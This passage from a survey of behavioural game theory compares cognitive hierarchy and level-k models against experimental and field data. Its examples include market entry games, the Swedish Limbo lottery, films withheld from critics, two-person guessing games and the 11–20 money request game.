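Brain imaging hasn't settled the question either. Coricelli and Nagel (2009), in *Neural correlates of depth of strategic reasoning in medial prefrontal cortex*, compared people playing the guessing game against human opponents and against a computer. They used the cognitive hierarchy model to separate high-level reasoners, who expect others to think strategically, from low-level ones, who expect random choices. High-level reasoners showed more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about what others think, and so did people who scored higher on a measure of strategic skill related to winning. A low-level player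 might show less activity because they can't follow other people's reasoning, or because they don't expect there to be any. Either may be true of someone who chooses 33 in a group of strangers, and finding out which would require changing what they believe about the strangers.

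## Market entry, a Swedish lottery and unreviewed films

People playing the guessing game for the first time end up far from equilibrium, but in market entry games they come close to it on the first attempt, without communication or feedback. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran pilot experiments with such a game and was surprised by how well equilibrium predicted the number of entrants. He wrote in 1988 that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". Camerer and colleagues consider their paper's main contribution to be that the cognitive hierarchy model explains both results.

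### Who enters, level by level

Suppose a market has room for a fraction d of the players, who all decide at the same time whether to enter. If no more than d enter, each entrant earns 1. If more than d enter, the entrants earn 0. Players who stay out earn 0.5 either way. There are so many players that no single decision affects the total, so a player should enter if they expect the share of entrants to be below d, and stay out if they expect it to be above d. In equilibrium the share is d. But all the players are in the same position, so none of them can tell whether to be among the entrants.

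Level-0 players enter half the time, whatever d is. Level-1 players expect half of the others to enter, so they enter only if d is above 0.5. With τ = 1.5, level-2 players again expect 40% of the others to be level 0 and 60% to be level 1. If d is below 0.5, they expect level 1 to stay out and total entry to be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so they enter only if d is above 0.2. If d is above 0.5, they expect all of level 1 to enter and total entry to be 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so they enter only if d is above 0.8.

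Repeating the calculation for the higher levels gives the following predictions.

| Room in the market (d) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total entry, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | out | out | out | 11% |
| 0.17 | out | out | in | 24% |
| 0.30 | out | in | out | 36% |
| 0.47 | out | in | in | 49% |
| 0.53 | in | out | out | 51% |
| 0.70 | in | out | in | 64% |
| 0.83 | in | in | out | 76% |
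| 0.90 | in | in | in | 89% |

Total entry stays close to d because each level fills the gaps it expects lower levels to leave. If players moved one after another and could see how many had already entered, exactly d of them would enter. Camerer and colleagues point out that higher-level players behave as if they were moving later and had seen what the lower levels did.

The model also predicts people's errors. In experiments, too many players enter small markets and too few enter large ones. In the model, half of the level-0 players enter whatever the market's size, so total entry stays between 11% and 89%.

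The level-k model does much worse here. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so expects an empty market when d is below 0.5 and a full one when it is above. Level 2 therefore does the opposite of level 1, level 3 does the opposite of level 2, and so on. As a result, total entry can take only two values, one for d below 0.5 and one for d above. With the same shares of each level as in the table, these are 41% and 59%. Other shares would change the two values, but no mix of levels makes entry rise steadily with d. This is one of the implausible predictions that led Camerer and colleagues to reject level-k beliefs.

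Camerer and colleagues' own model guarantees that entry rises steadily with d only if τ is at most about 1.25. Entry can drop at the midpoint because level-1 players stay out just below d = 0.5 and enter just above it, which gives higher levels a reason to do the opposite. Entry is certain to rise across the midpoint if level-1 players outnumber all the higher levels combined, which with Poisson shares means 1 + 2τ ≥ e^τ. Camerer and colleagues present this as an exact limit, but it is slightly too strict. Once levels 2 and 3 together outnumber level 1, level-4 players expect them to overfill a market just under one half, and stay out. At τ = 1.4 entry still rises across the midpoint, and at τ = 1.5 it drops only from 50.2% to 49.8%. They suggested looking for the drop by comparing d = 0.49 with d = 0.51 in a large group, but at τ = 1.5 that comparison would miss it, because the drop is confined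 to values within about 0.003 of the midpoint.

Forty-eight students from Caltech and a nearby community college played the game in groups of twelve. The market had room for 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 entrants, successful entrants earned $1, and the students got no feedback between games. The fitted model predicted entry rates with a root-mean-square error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 7 for equilibrium. The fitted τ was 0.73, which puts 48% of the students at level 0, so the model treats almost half of them as deciding at random whether to enter.

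Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010) note in *Strategic Thinking* that people in market entry experiments coordinate better than the symmetric equilibrium predicts. In that equilibrium, everyone enters with the same probability, so the number of entrants varies by chance and the market is often too full or too empty. Differences in level can explain the better coordination, since they divide otherwise identical players into some who definitely enter and some who definitely don't.

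### When mistakes cancel out

In an entry game, the best reply to too many entrants is to stay out, so higher-level players offset the mistakes of lower-level ones. In the guessing game, the best reply to a high average is still a fairly high number, so higher-level players also guess too high, though by less. The same people can therefore play near equilibrium in one game and far from it in the other.

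Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested this contrast in a pricing experiment, which Camerer and colleagues reanalysed. Groups of four chose prices from 1 to 30, and the equilibrium price was 11 or 14 depending on a player's costs. When players earned most by pricing high while the others priced low, the median prices were 11 and 14. When they earned most by matching the others, the medians were 21 and 22.5. With τ = 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts 11 and 14 in the first case and 21 and 26 in the second.

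To get these predictions, Camerer and colleagues had to add the assumptions that players don't adjust their payoffs for the general price level, although the rules required it, and that level-1 players expect the average of three random prices to vary as much as a single price. The best-fitting values of τ also differed widely, at 2.6 and 0.6. Underestimating the other players reduced a player's payoff more in the first case, so people may have thought harder about it.

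### The stag hunt

Some games have several equilibria, and equilibrium theory alone doesn't predict which one people will play. In a stag hunt, each player chooses between a cooperative action, which pays 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, and a safe action, which always pays x, a number between 0 and 1. Everyone cooperating is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing safe.

In a pair, a level-1 player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability 1/2, and so cooperates if x is below 0.5. In a group of three, both of the others have to cooperate. A level-1 player gives this a probability of 1/4, and so cooperates only if x is below 0.25. Both actions are equilibrium strategies, so every higher level makes the same choice as level 1. If x is between 0.25 and 0.5 and τ is 1.5, 89% of players should cooperate in pairs and 89% should play safe in groups of three. The rest are level-0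 players who happen to choose the other action.

The model gets the direction of this effect right, since larger groups in experiments end up in the safe but worse equilibrium more often. As the model also predicts, people in two-person games of this kind tend to choose the equilibrium that is less risky if the partner is equally likely to take either action. But the stag hunt is a weak test of the hierarchy itself. The level-k model makes the same prediction, because all higher levels choose the same action as level 1, and the share of players choosing that action rises only from 82% to 93% as τ goes from 1 to 2. The predicted fall in cooperation from 89% to 11% when one person joins is also more abrupt than one would expect from real people.

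### One τ for five sets of games

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for the entry games and four other sets of games, all played without feedback. Three of these sets contained matrix games with two to four actions and came from Stahl and Wilson, from Cooper and Van Huyck, and from Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta. The fourth contained 22 games in which equilibrium requires players to randomise. Over these 60 games, the median estimate was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The estimates ranged from 0 to 15.9.

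The last three columns below give the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, in predicting the share of players who choose each action.

| Data set | Games | Common τ | 95% interval | Error with own τ | Error with τ from the other sets | Error of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and Wilson | 12 | 1.54 | 1.39–1.67 | 18 | 20 | 30 |
| Cooper and Van Huyck | 8 | 0.82 | 0.74–0.87 | 12 | 18 | 45 |
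| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | 13 | 1.73 | 1.53–2.13 | 10 | 15 | 37 |
| Games with randomised equilibria | 22 | 1.48 | 1.30–1.78 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Market entry | 5 | 0.73 | 0.42–1.07 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

The second error column shows how well the model carries over to new games. In the matrix games, a τ estimated from the other experiments still predicts much better than equilibrium, although equilibrium is easy to beat there because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same action. In the entry games, the model can explain what Kahneman called magic if τ is fitted to those games, but with a τ from the other experiments it predicts barely better than equilibrium.

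Camerer and colleagues left out three of Stahl and Wilson's twelve games when estimating the figure of 1.54, because including them would have brought the common τ down to 0. In those three games, many people chose an equilibrium action that no level reaches, as in the game with actions X, Y and Z described earlier.

Camerer and colleagues also judged each theory by how much more a player would have earned by best-responding to its forecasts, as a share of the gain from knowing exactly how the others played. With τ taken from the other data sets, the cognitive hierarchy model captured 17% of this gain in the entry games and between 26% and 71% in the other games. Equilibrium captured 3% in the entry games and 10% to 39% in the matrix games, but following it in the games with randomised equilibria would have lowered earnings. Later work on larger collections of matrix games cast further doubt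 on the general use of τ = 1.5.

### The lowest unique number

On 29 January 2007, the Swedish state gambling company Svenska Spel launched a daily game called Limbo, which Stefan Molin had invented after taking a course in game theory. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Learning to play*, players staked 10 kronor on a number from 1 to 99,999, and whoever chose the lowest number that no one else had chosen won about 100,000 kronor (about $14,000). *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011), by Robert Östling, Joseph Tao-yi Wang, Eileen Chou and Colin Camerer, compares 49 days of bets, an average of 53,783 a day, with the predictions of equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model.

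A low number is more likely to win if it is unique, but it is also more likely to attract other players, so in a symmetric equilibrium everyone has to randomise. Östling, Wang and colleagues work out the case of three players and three numbers in the *Online Appendix for "Testing Game Theory in the Field"*. Each player picks 1 with probability 0.464, and 2 and 3 with probability 0.268 each. The number 1 wins if both opponents avoid it, which has probability 0.536² = 0.287. The number 3 wins if both opponents pick 1 or both pick 2, which has probability 0.464² + 0.268² = 0.287. The number 2 has the same chance, so no player gains by switching numbers.

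For the full game, Östling and his co-authors assumed that the number of players varies from day to day according to a Poisson distribution. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which players use every number and choose lower ones more often (restated in *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning*, 2023). With an average of 53,783 players, each has a chance of winning of roughly 1 in 53,783. A player who picks 1 wins only if nobody else picks it, and the chance of that is this low when about 11 people pick it on an average day. The expected number of bets falls slowly as the numbers get higher, then steeply, and practically nobody should choose a number above 5,518. It is very unlikely that any player worked out this equilibrium.

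Wang and Östling report in *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games* that players in the early rounds chose very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round ones. The cognitive hierarchy model can explain the first two departures. Level-0 players spread their bets over all 99,999 numbers, which accounts for the very high choices. If everyone did this, nobody would pick the number 1 in 58% of rounds, so level-1 players choose the lowest numbers. Level-2 players expect this and choose somewhat higher numbers.

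Östling and colleagues added logit errors to this model and fitted it separately for each week. The table shows how much of the actual distribution of bets each model's predicted distribution covers.

| Week | Fitted τ | Cognitive hierarchy | Equilibrium | Equilibrium with fitted number of players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 63% | 49% | 54% |
| 2 | 3.17 | 73% | 61% | 69% |
| 3 | 4.17 | 79% | 67% | 74% |
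| 4 | 4.64 | 80% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | 5.02 | 82% | 70% | 79% |
| 6 | 6.76 | 82% | 76% | 80% |
| 7 | 6.12 | 82% | 76% | 80% |

Play moved quickly towards equilibrium but hadn't reached it by the end of the data. After grouping the numbers into blocks of 500, Östling and colleagues could reject equilibrium in all seven weeks, but the cognitive hierarchy model only in the first two. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted two parameters of the hierarchy model to the data and didn't fit any for equilibrium. The last column shows a version of equilibrium with one fitted parameter, which assumes that everyone misjudges how many people are playing. In the best fit, players believe there are 22,319 players in the first week and 41,549 in the last, well below the true numbers. By week 6 this version covers almost as much of the distribution as the hierarchy model does. But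 it is hard to see why players would keep making this mistake for seven weeks when Svenska Spel's website showed the number of bets.

The rise in τ from 1.8 to over 6 may simply be how the hierarchy model describes players who have learned from past results. They are unlikely to have learned to think six steps ahead. Svenska Spel announced the winning numbers every day on television and online, and anyone could look up how often people had chosen each number. In *Learning by Imitation in Games*, Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2014) explain the change without any reasoning about other players. In their model, the more often a number has won, the more people favour it and nearby numbers. Only the first week's estimate comes close to measuring initial play, and it is similar to the laboratory values.

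Limbo also differed from the game in the theory. Players could ask a computer to pick a random number for them, so some of the apparent level-0 play really was random. They could place up to six bets, and some cooperated. Svenska Spel closed the game on 24 March, after a newspaper revealed that organised groups had been winning up to 90,000 kronor at a time. The Local's *Game stopped after cheat allegations* reported that these groups had left ordinary players with little chance.

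A laboratory version avoided these problems. At the University of California, Los Angeles, 152 people played 49 rounds with numbers from 1 to 99, an average of 26.9 active players and a prize of $7. They learned only the winning number after each round. Play similarly departed from equilibrium early on and then moved rapidly towards it. With τ fixed at 1.5, a value taken from other games, and only the precision of choices fitted, the log likelihood for the first seven rounds was −79, compared with −77 for the best-fitting τ and −193 for equilibrium. (These figures leave out numbers above 16, which equilibrium practically rules out.) A τ of 1.5 fitted better than equilibrium in six of the experiment's seven blocks of seven rounds.

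Players' accounts of their own thinking were less orderly. One player gave up on logic, "started mentally singing scales" and typed in whatever number came up. The strategies players described were not significantly related to their earnings. This is expected near equilibrium, because every number in use has about the same chance of winning.

### Films that critics don't see

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but they withhold about one in ten. If moviegoers and studios reason fully, withholding a film shouldn't benefit the studio. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and studios withhold every film below 50. Moviegoers who understand this expect a withheld film to have a quality of 25, so studios would do better to show critics any film above 25. Moviegoers then expect a withheld film to have a quality of 12.5, and the cutoff keeps falling until studios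 withhold only the very worst films and moviegoers treat a lack of reviews as proof that a film is terrible.

Someone who stops reasoning early will overestimate the quality of films withheld from critics before release. In *To Review or Not to Review*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 films with a wide release in the United States and found that withheld films earned 10 to 30% more at the domestic box office than similar films shown to critics in advance. The comparison controls for quality, budget, advertising, number of cinemas, the fame of the stars and genre. Quality is measured by critics' ratings, which are available even for withheld films because critics review them after release.

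Studios choose which films to withhold, so the extra revenue could have another cause. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, compared withheld films with reviewed ones that had been about equally likely to be withheld, and the revenue difference grew to between 35 and 55%. The effect was large for films from 2006 to 2009, when studios withheld 18%, but not significant for films from 2000 to 2005, when they withheld 6%.

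Withheld films with unusually large marketing budgets did worse, which counts against the rival explanation that studios withhold bad films that happen to have a brilliant trailer. If that were the reason, studios should advertise these films heavily and profit from it. Viewers also rated withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable reviewed films, which suggests that they were disappointed, not that they liked films that critics hate. The timing of reviews also fits the limited-reasoning explanation. The effect was weaker abroad, where films often open after the American reviews have appeared, and an earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review*, with 856 films, found no effect in foreign markets or DVD sales.

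Many people may never notice that the reviews are missing, and this possibility is harder to rule out. They would expect a film of average quality, just like someone who notices and draws no conclusion. Brown and colleagues accept that many moviegoers may not know whether critics have seen a film. Their model requires only that moviegoers hold a mistaken belief about the film's quality, but if some hold it because they didn't notice the missing reviews, the number of reasoning steps the model attributes to them partly measures inattention.

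In that model, a level-0 moviegoer expects a withheld film to have a quality of 50 and a level-1 moviegoer expects 25. With τ at 1.64, the value that fits the years 2000 to 2005, level 2 expects 17 and the highest levels about 13. The average moviegoer expects 25, but the true average for these films was 13.5. The model predicts that withholding a film raises its revenue by 10.5% in the first period and 17.7% in the second, compared with observed increases of 5.9% and 30.1%. The equilibrium version treats withheld films as random mistakes by studios and predicts that withholding lowers revenue by 10.1% and 7.5%.

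The estimate of 1.64 has a standard error of 9.9, so although it is close to laboratory estimates, the data are compatible with almost any amount of reasoning. The estimate for moviegoers in the second period is 0. Brown and colleagues also had to change the model's starting point, because moviegoers who chose at random would buy far too many tickets. They concede that special assumptions for each game are "not ideal".

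Studios' behavior required a separate τ, which was 100 in the first period, the highest value the estimation allowed, and 5.0 in the second. A studio that expected moviegoers to infer nothing from missing reviews would withhold every below-average film from critics, but real studios withheld far fewer. Brown and colleagues think studios at first overestimated how much moviegoers would infer, then gradually learned that withholding was profitable. That doesn't explain why moviegoers, after years of disappointing films, seemed to infer even less than before. Brown and colleagues speculate that new and inexperienced moviegoers keep replacing those who have learned, since a third of tickets go to people aged 12 to 24.

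## Finding one person's level in two-person guessing games

Estimates of τ describe groups. They don't show which rule any one person follows, because a single choice usually fits several rules. In the guessing game with a multiplier of two-thirds, a level-2 player chooses 22. So does someone who rules out the dominated numbers above 66.7, expects the others to choose evenly from the rest, and takes two-thirds of the resulting average. Someone with a hunch that the average will be 33 also chooses 22. Nagel's test against iterated elimination covered only players who choose the highest number left, so the clusters near 33 and 22 could still include people who eliminate dominated numbers before averaging the rest.

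In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) dealt with this problem by having each person play 16 different games in which such rules lead to different guesses.

### Sixteen games per person

In these games, each player has a lower limit of 100 or 300, an upper limit of 500 or 900, and a target of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. Players earn more the closer their guess is to their own target times their partner's guess. Unlike in Grosskopf and Nagel's two-person game, no guess is best whatever the partner does, so players have to predict their partner's guess.

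The 88 participants, nearly all students at the University of California, San Diego, got no feedback between games and changed partners each time. They were paid for five games drawn at random, up to $12 per game. To see the limits and targets, 71 of them had to open boxes on the screen with a mouse, one at a time, while the software recorded the order. The other 17 saw all the numbers throughout, and their guesses didn't differ significantly from the others'.

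In one of the games, a player with limits of 300 and 900 and a target of 0.7 faces a partner with limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 1.3. Six rules give six different guesses:

| Rule | What the player expects from the partner | Player's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Anything from 100 to 900, averaging 500 | 0.7 × 500 = 350 |
| Level 2 | A level-1 guess, 1.3 × 600 = 780 | 0.7 × 780 = 546 |
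| Level 3 | A level-2 guess, 1.3 × 350 = 455 | 0.7 × 455 = 318.5 |
| One round of elimination | Anything from 390 to 900, averaging 645 | 0.7 × 645 = 451.5 |
| Two rounds of elimination | Anything from 390 to 819, averaging 604.5 | 0.7 × 604.5 = 423.2 |
| Equilibrium | 390 | 300 |

In the first round of elimination, the partner has no reason to guess below 1.3 × 300 = 390, because the player can't guess below 300. In the second round, the partner works out that the player has no reason to guess above 0.7 × 900 = 630, so the partner has no reason to guess above 1.3 × 630 = 819. In equilibrium, the player would like to guess 0.7 × 390 = 273 but has to guess 300, the lower limit.

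The equilibrium depends on whether the product of the two targets is above or below 1. Here it is 0.91, so each round of best responses lowers the guesses until one player reaches a lower limit. In a similar game with a product of 1.05, the guesses rise, and the player's equilibrium guess is the upper limit of 500. A level-1 player guesses 350 in both games.

Any two of the rules give different guesses in at least eight of the 16 games, so a person's full set of guesses can show which rule they are following.

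### What the guesses and look-ups revealed

Of the 88 people, 43 matched one rule to within 0.5 in at least seven of the 16 games. This would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance, because players had between 200 and 800 whole numbers to choose from in each game. But only 27 of the 43 followed their rule exactly in more than half of the games, and three did so in all 16.

The last column below gives the final classification, which also uses near misses, statistical checks and the look-ups.

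| Rule | People with at least 7 exact matches | Share of their guesses that matched | Final classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20 | 68% | 29 |
| Level 2 | 12 | 72% | 14 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 48% | 1 |
| One or two rounds of elimination | 0 | – | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 54% | 10 |
| Best response to how people actually played | 0 | – | 1 |
| None of these | 45 | – | 33 |

The absence of elimination is a new result, because in a 2001 look-up study by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Bruno Broseta, with 18 matrix games and nine possible rules, many people seemed to do one round of elimination. But games with only a few actions are poor at separating that rule from level 2. The two rules give different guesses in 13 of the 16 guessing games, so people's guesses showed which rule they were using, and almost nobody was eliminating.

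The look-ups are informative because each rule uses different numbers. A level-1 player needs only the partner's two limits and their own target. A level-2 player must also combine their own limits with the partner's target to work out what the partner will guess. Someone looking for the equilibrium must compare the two targets. Costa-Gomes and Crawford assumed that people open boxes one directly after the other when they want to combine the numbers inside, and measured how closely each person's sequence of look-ups fitted each rule.

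The look-ups mostly agreed with the guesses. Taking them into account moved two people from level 2 to level 1, made four other classifications doubtful, and reduced the number of people with a clear rule from 58 to 55. One of the doubtful cases was someone who made nine exact level-1 guesses but kept opening the box with their own target after opening one of the partner's limits and before opening the other. Costa-Gomes and Crawford believe that this person was at level 1 but opened the boxes in a different order from the one assumed in the analysis.

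That leaves 33 people. Costa-Gomes and Crawford checked whether they shared a rule that the list had missed by treating each person's 16 guesses as a rule and testing whether it described anyone else better than the standard rules did. They found only five small clusters, with 11 people in total, and they doubt that any model will do much better than random choice for the rest. Still, 31 of the 45 people without a clear signature weren't guessing blindly, since they chose dominated numbers less than 20% of the time, compared with 38% for random guesses.

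Even people who clearly followed level 2, level 3 or equilibrium in other games broke their rule much more often when one target was above 1 and the other below. Where level 3 and equilibrium differ, the eight apparent equilibrium players made 44 guesses that departed from equilibrium, all in the direction of level 3. Some of them may have used one rule in easy games and another in hard ones.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford attribute the level-k players' departures from equilibrium to their beliefs about the partner. They argue that anyone who repeatedly chooses the exact number a level predicts has understood the payoffs and is trying to maximise them. In separate sessions they taught 148 people a rule, and a large majority could then apply it, even when the rule was equilibrium. But people who can apply a rule after training might not have thought of it themselves, so limited reasoning remains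 a possible explanation.

The experiment also can't distinguish between the two models. Under its payoffs, the best reply to a mixture of opponents is the best reply to the median opponent. With τ at 1.5, players at levels 2 and 3 of the cognitive hierarchy therefore make the same guess as a level-2 player in the level-k model.

### Whether the level belongs to the person

If a level is a lasting trait, like height, someone's level in one game should help predict their choice in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber tested this in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2014). They had 116 Ohio State University undergraduates play six two-person guessing games of the kind just described and four new "undercutting" games.

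Georganas and colleagues designed undercutting games to make people think in levels. In the simplest one, both players choose a number from 1 to 7. If the other player chooses 4 or less, a player wins $10 from them by choosing exactly one less. If the other player chooses more than 4, a player wins the $10 by choosing 4. The best choice against a random opponent is 4, so level 1 chooses 4, level 2 chooses 3, level 3 chooses 2 and all higher levels choose 1, which is also the equilibrium.

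They then calculated how often a person had the same level in two games, and how often this would happen if each person's levels in the two games were unrelated. They did the same for the 2006 data.

| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Undercutting games with guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |
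| Two guessing games, 2006 data | 41.9% | 32.3% |

People's levels were fairly stable across the undercutting games but barely more stable than chance across the guessing games. They were not at all stable between the two families. The ranking of people by level was not stable between families either. If Ann had a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games, Bob was slightly more likely than Ann to have the higher level in the guessing games.

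The guessing-game figures probably understate stability somewhat. Georganas and colleagues assigned a level from one guess per game, and only 14% of the guesses exactly matched level 1, 2, 3 or equilibrium. They assigned the rest to whichever rule fitted best, and they note that this procedure would label many people as level 1 even if they guessed at random. However, when they compared families of games, they pooled all the games in each family and still found no stability.

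Before playing, everyone took five short tests: an IQ test, a memory test, a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and a bidding problem. Most scores were unrelated to players' levels. In the undercutting games, people at levels 0 and 1 did worse at reading emotions. In the guessing games, level-2 players did best on the puzzles, ahead of those at level 3 or equilibrium. Level 2 was also the most profitable level, because most opponents looked like level 1, so a higher level need not mean a cleverer player.

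In *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024) found the same inconsistency without having to infer levels from near misses. Their subjects played five classes of games. One of these, the traveller's dilemma, shows how the method works. Two players each claim an amount from 110 to 200, in steps of 10. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty. Each player's bonus and penalty are either 20 or 80, and the two players' amounts can differ.

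A level-1 player with a bonus of 20 does equally well by claiming 160 or 170, and one with a bonus of 80 does best by claiming 110. The opponent's bonus makes no difference. A level-2 player claims 10 less than a level-1 opponent would, or 110 if that opponent would already claim the minimum, so this claim depends only on the opponent's bonus. Someone who sticks to one of these levels should therefore react to changes in only one of the two bonuses.

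In an earlier working paper on the experiment, Cooper and colleagues report that virtually nobody kept to one level across three classes of games. Even within a class of four games, only about 20% of subjects clearly behaved like one level, either level 1 or level 2. A statistical model that allowed for mistakes assigned 89% of people to types that switch between levels. About half of these switched only when they moved to a new class of games, which resembles the partial stability in the undercutting games. People rarely chose dominated actions in the last class, when they were most tired, so confusion is unlikely to explain the switching.

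### Evidence for a more stable trait

The first test of whether individuals keep the same rule across games was encouraging. Stahl and Wilson estimated each person's rule from nine matrix games and classified 35 of 48 people as stable in three others. As Georganas and colleagues note, the test was lenient, because a person counted as stable if the estimated rule had a probability of at least 15% given the later choices. All twelve games were also of the same kind.

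Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, suspected that people's levels shift because their beliefs about their opponents change, so they told 293 participants in Taiwan that they were playing against fully rational computers. Participants played two-person guessing games and four-player "ring" games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's. The fourth player has a dominant action, so the third player can work out their best action, then the second, then the first. Chen and colleagues measured each person's level by how many rounds of eliminating dominated actions their choices survived.

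Against the computers, 38.2% of people had the same level in both kinds of game, compared with 32.8% expected by chance. Against choices that other participants had made, 41.3% did, compared with 40.3% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues call levels against the computers "remarkably stable". That is too strong, because the gap is about five points and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058).

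Consistency varied by level, which the single percentage doesn't show. Of the 74 people who reasoned all the way to the end in the ring games, 70% also did so in the guessing games, compared with 16% of everyone else. Only five of the 73 people at level 2 in the ring games were also at level 2 in the guessing games, and none of the 25 at level 3 stayed there. The ability to follow a chain of reasoning to its end seems to be a fairly stable trait, but the number of steps taken by people who stop sooner doesn't.

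Research on cognitive ability is compatible with this. In a repeated guessing game, Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, found that people with higher cognitive ability had higher levels, earned more and chose numbers closer to equilibrium. The average level of these people also rose when their opponents had higher ability. In Cooper and colleagues' data, people with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to use a high level in a given game, but they too switched between levels. Ability can therefore raise a person's average level without determining their level in each game. Gill and Prowse didn't test whether the same person had the same level in a different kind of game.

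### Why the studies disagree

Participants in the 2006 experiment read 19 screens of instructions and had to pass a test on finding their own best response to a partner's guess and the partner's best response to theirs. A fifth of those who had to open boxes failed or withdrew before the games began. Georganas and colleagues gave their participants five printed pages of instructions and no test, and they suspect that the earlier test prompted people to think in levels. Crawford and colleagues defend such tests by arguing that most people outside the laboratory understand how their payoffs work.

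Preparation can't be the whole explanation, because the 2006 participants didn't keep to one level very reliably either. Their low rate of 41.9% is consistent with the clear signatures, because Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave each person the rule that best described all 16 guesses. Someone can match level 1 exactly in seven games, do something else in the other nine, and still be labeled level 1. Half of the participants also had no clear signature.

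The choice of games matters too. Someone who has worked out how to undercut by one can use the same idea in four similar matrices, without any general habit of thinking a fixed number of steps ahead. It is less clear that people in the guessing games were calculating best responses at all. In a draft of their paper, Georganas and colleagues report that when they altered the payoffs of a guessing game to create dominant choices, very few people made those choices and behaviour hardly changed. They conclude that level-k reasoning is one of several methods people use, and that only some games prompt it.

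Chen and colleagues instead emphasise beliefs, since a person may expect clever opponents in one game and careless ones in another. This could explain some of the instability between very different games. It is less convincing for Cooper and colleagues' experiment, where people switched levels between games that differed only in the size of a payoff. Cooper and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs can't easily account for their results, and suggest that ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, might explain them.

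The models can still predict what a group will do, as long as the share of people at each level stays roughly the same from game to game. Cooper and colleagues estimated how often people used each level in four of their classes of games and used the result to predict play in the fifth. They did well for the group as a whole, despite their poor results for individuals. The shares varied more in Georganas and colleagues' guessing games, from 37% to 71% for level 1 and from 1% to 43% for level 0.

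## Ability and belief in the 11–20 money request game

In the guessing games with limits and targets, players had to do several multiplications to find a best response, and it was unclear how many were trying to find one. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game in which players only have to subtract one. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

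Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, the largest sure amount, so 20 is a natural level 0. Level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. Level 1 also asks for 19 if level 0 chooses at random, so researchers don't have to settle what level 0 does. Players don't need exact beliefs either, since 18 is the best choice for anyone who thinks the other player will ask for 19 with a probability above 52.5%, whatever else the other might do. The bonus doesn't reduce the other player's payoff, so kindness is no reason to avoid trying for it.

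### The equilibrium

The best response to any request above 11 is to ask for one less, and the best response to 11 is 20. No pair of fixed requests is therefore an equilibrium, so players have to randomise. Let p(n) be the probability that the other player asks for n. A request of n below 20 earns n + 20 × p(n+1) on average, and a request of 20 always earns 20.

If nobody asked for 20, a request of 19 could never win the bonus and would be worse than 20. Nobody would then ask for 19 either, which would rule out 18, and so on down. Some players must therefore ask for 20, and every other request in use must also be worth exactly 20:

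19 + 20 × p(20) = 20, so p(20) = 5%

18 + 20 × p(19) = 20, so p(19) = 10%

17 + 20 × p(18) = 20, so p(18) = 15%

16 + 20 × p(17) = 20, so p(17) = 20%

15 + 20 × p(16) = 20, so p(16) = 25%

These add up to 75%. For 14 to be worth 20 as well, 30% of players would have to ask for 15. The remaining 25% all ask for 15, which makes 14 worth only 19, so nobody asks for 14 or less.

### What people asked for

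Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to economics students at Tel Aviv University who hadn't studied game theory. They also tried two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the costless version, every number below 20 pays 17 shekels plus any bonus, so a second or third undercut costs nothing extra. Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k Reasoning and Time Pressure in the 11-20 Money Request Game*, ran the basic version in Innsbruck. Some players had three minutes to read the details and decide, and others had 15 seconds.

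The table shows the percentage of players who made each request.

| Version | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (basic and cycle) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Basic, 108 people | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Cycle, 72 people | 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| Costless, 53 people | 8 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |
| Basic, three minutes, 80 people | 14 | 6 | 5 | 15 | 34 | 19 | 8 |
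| Basic, 15 seconds, 65 people | 22 | 20 | 5 | 18 | 17 | 11 | 8 |

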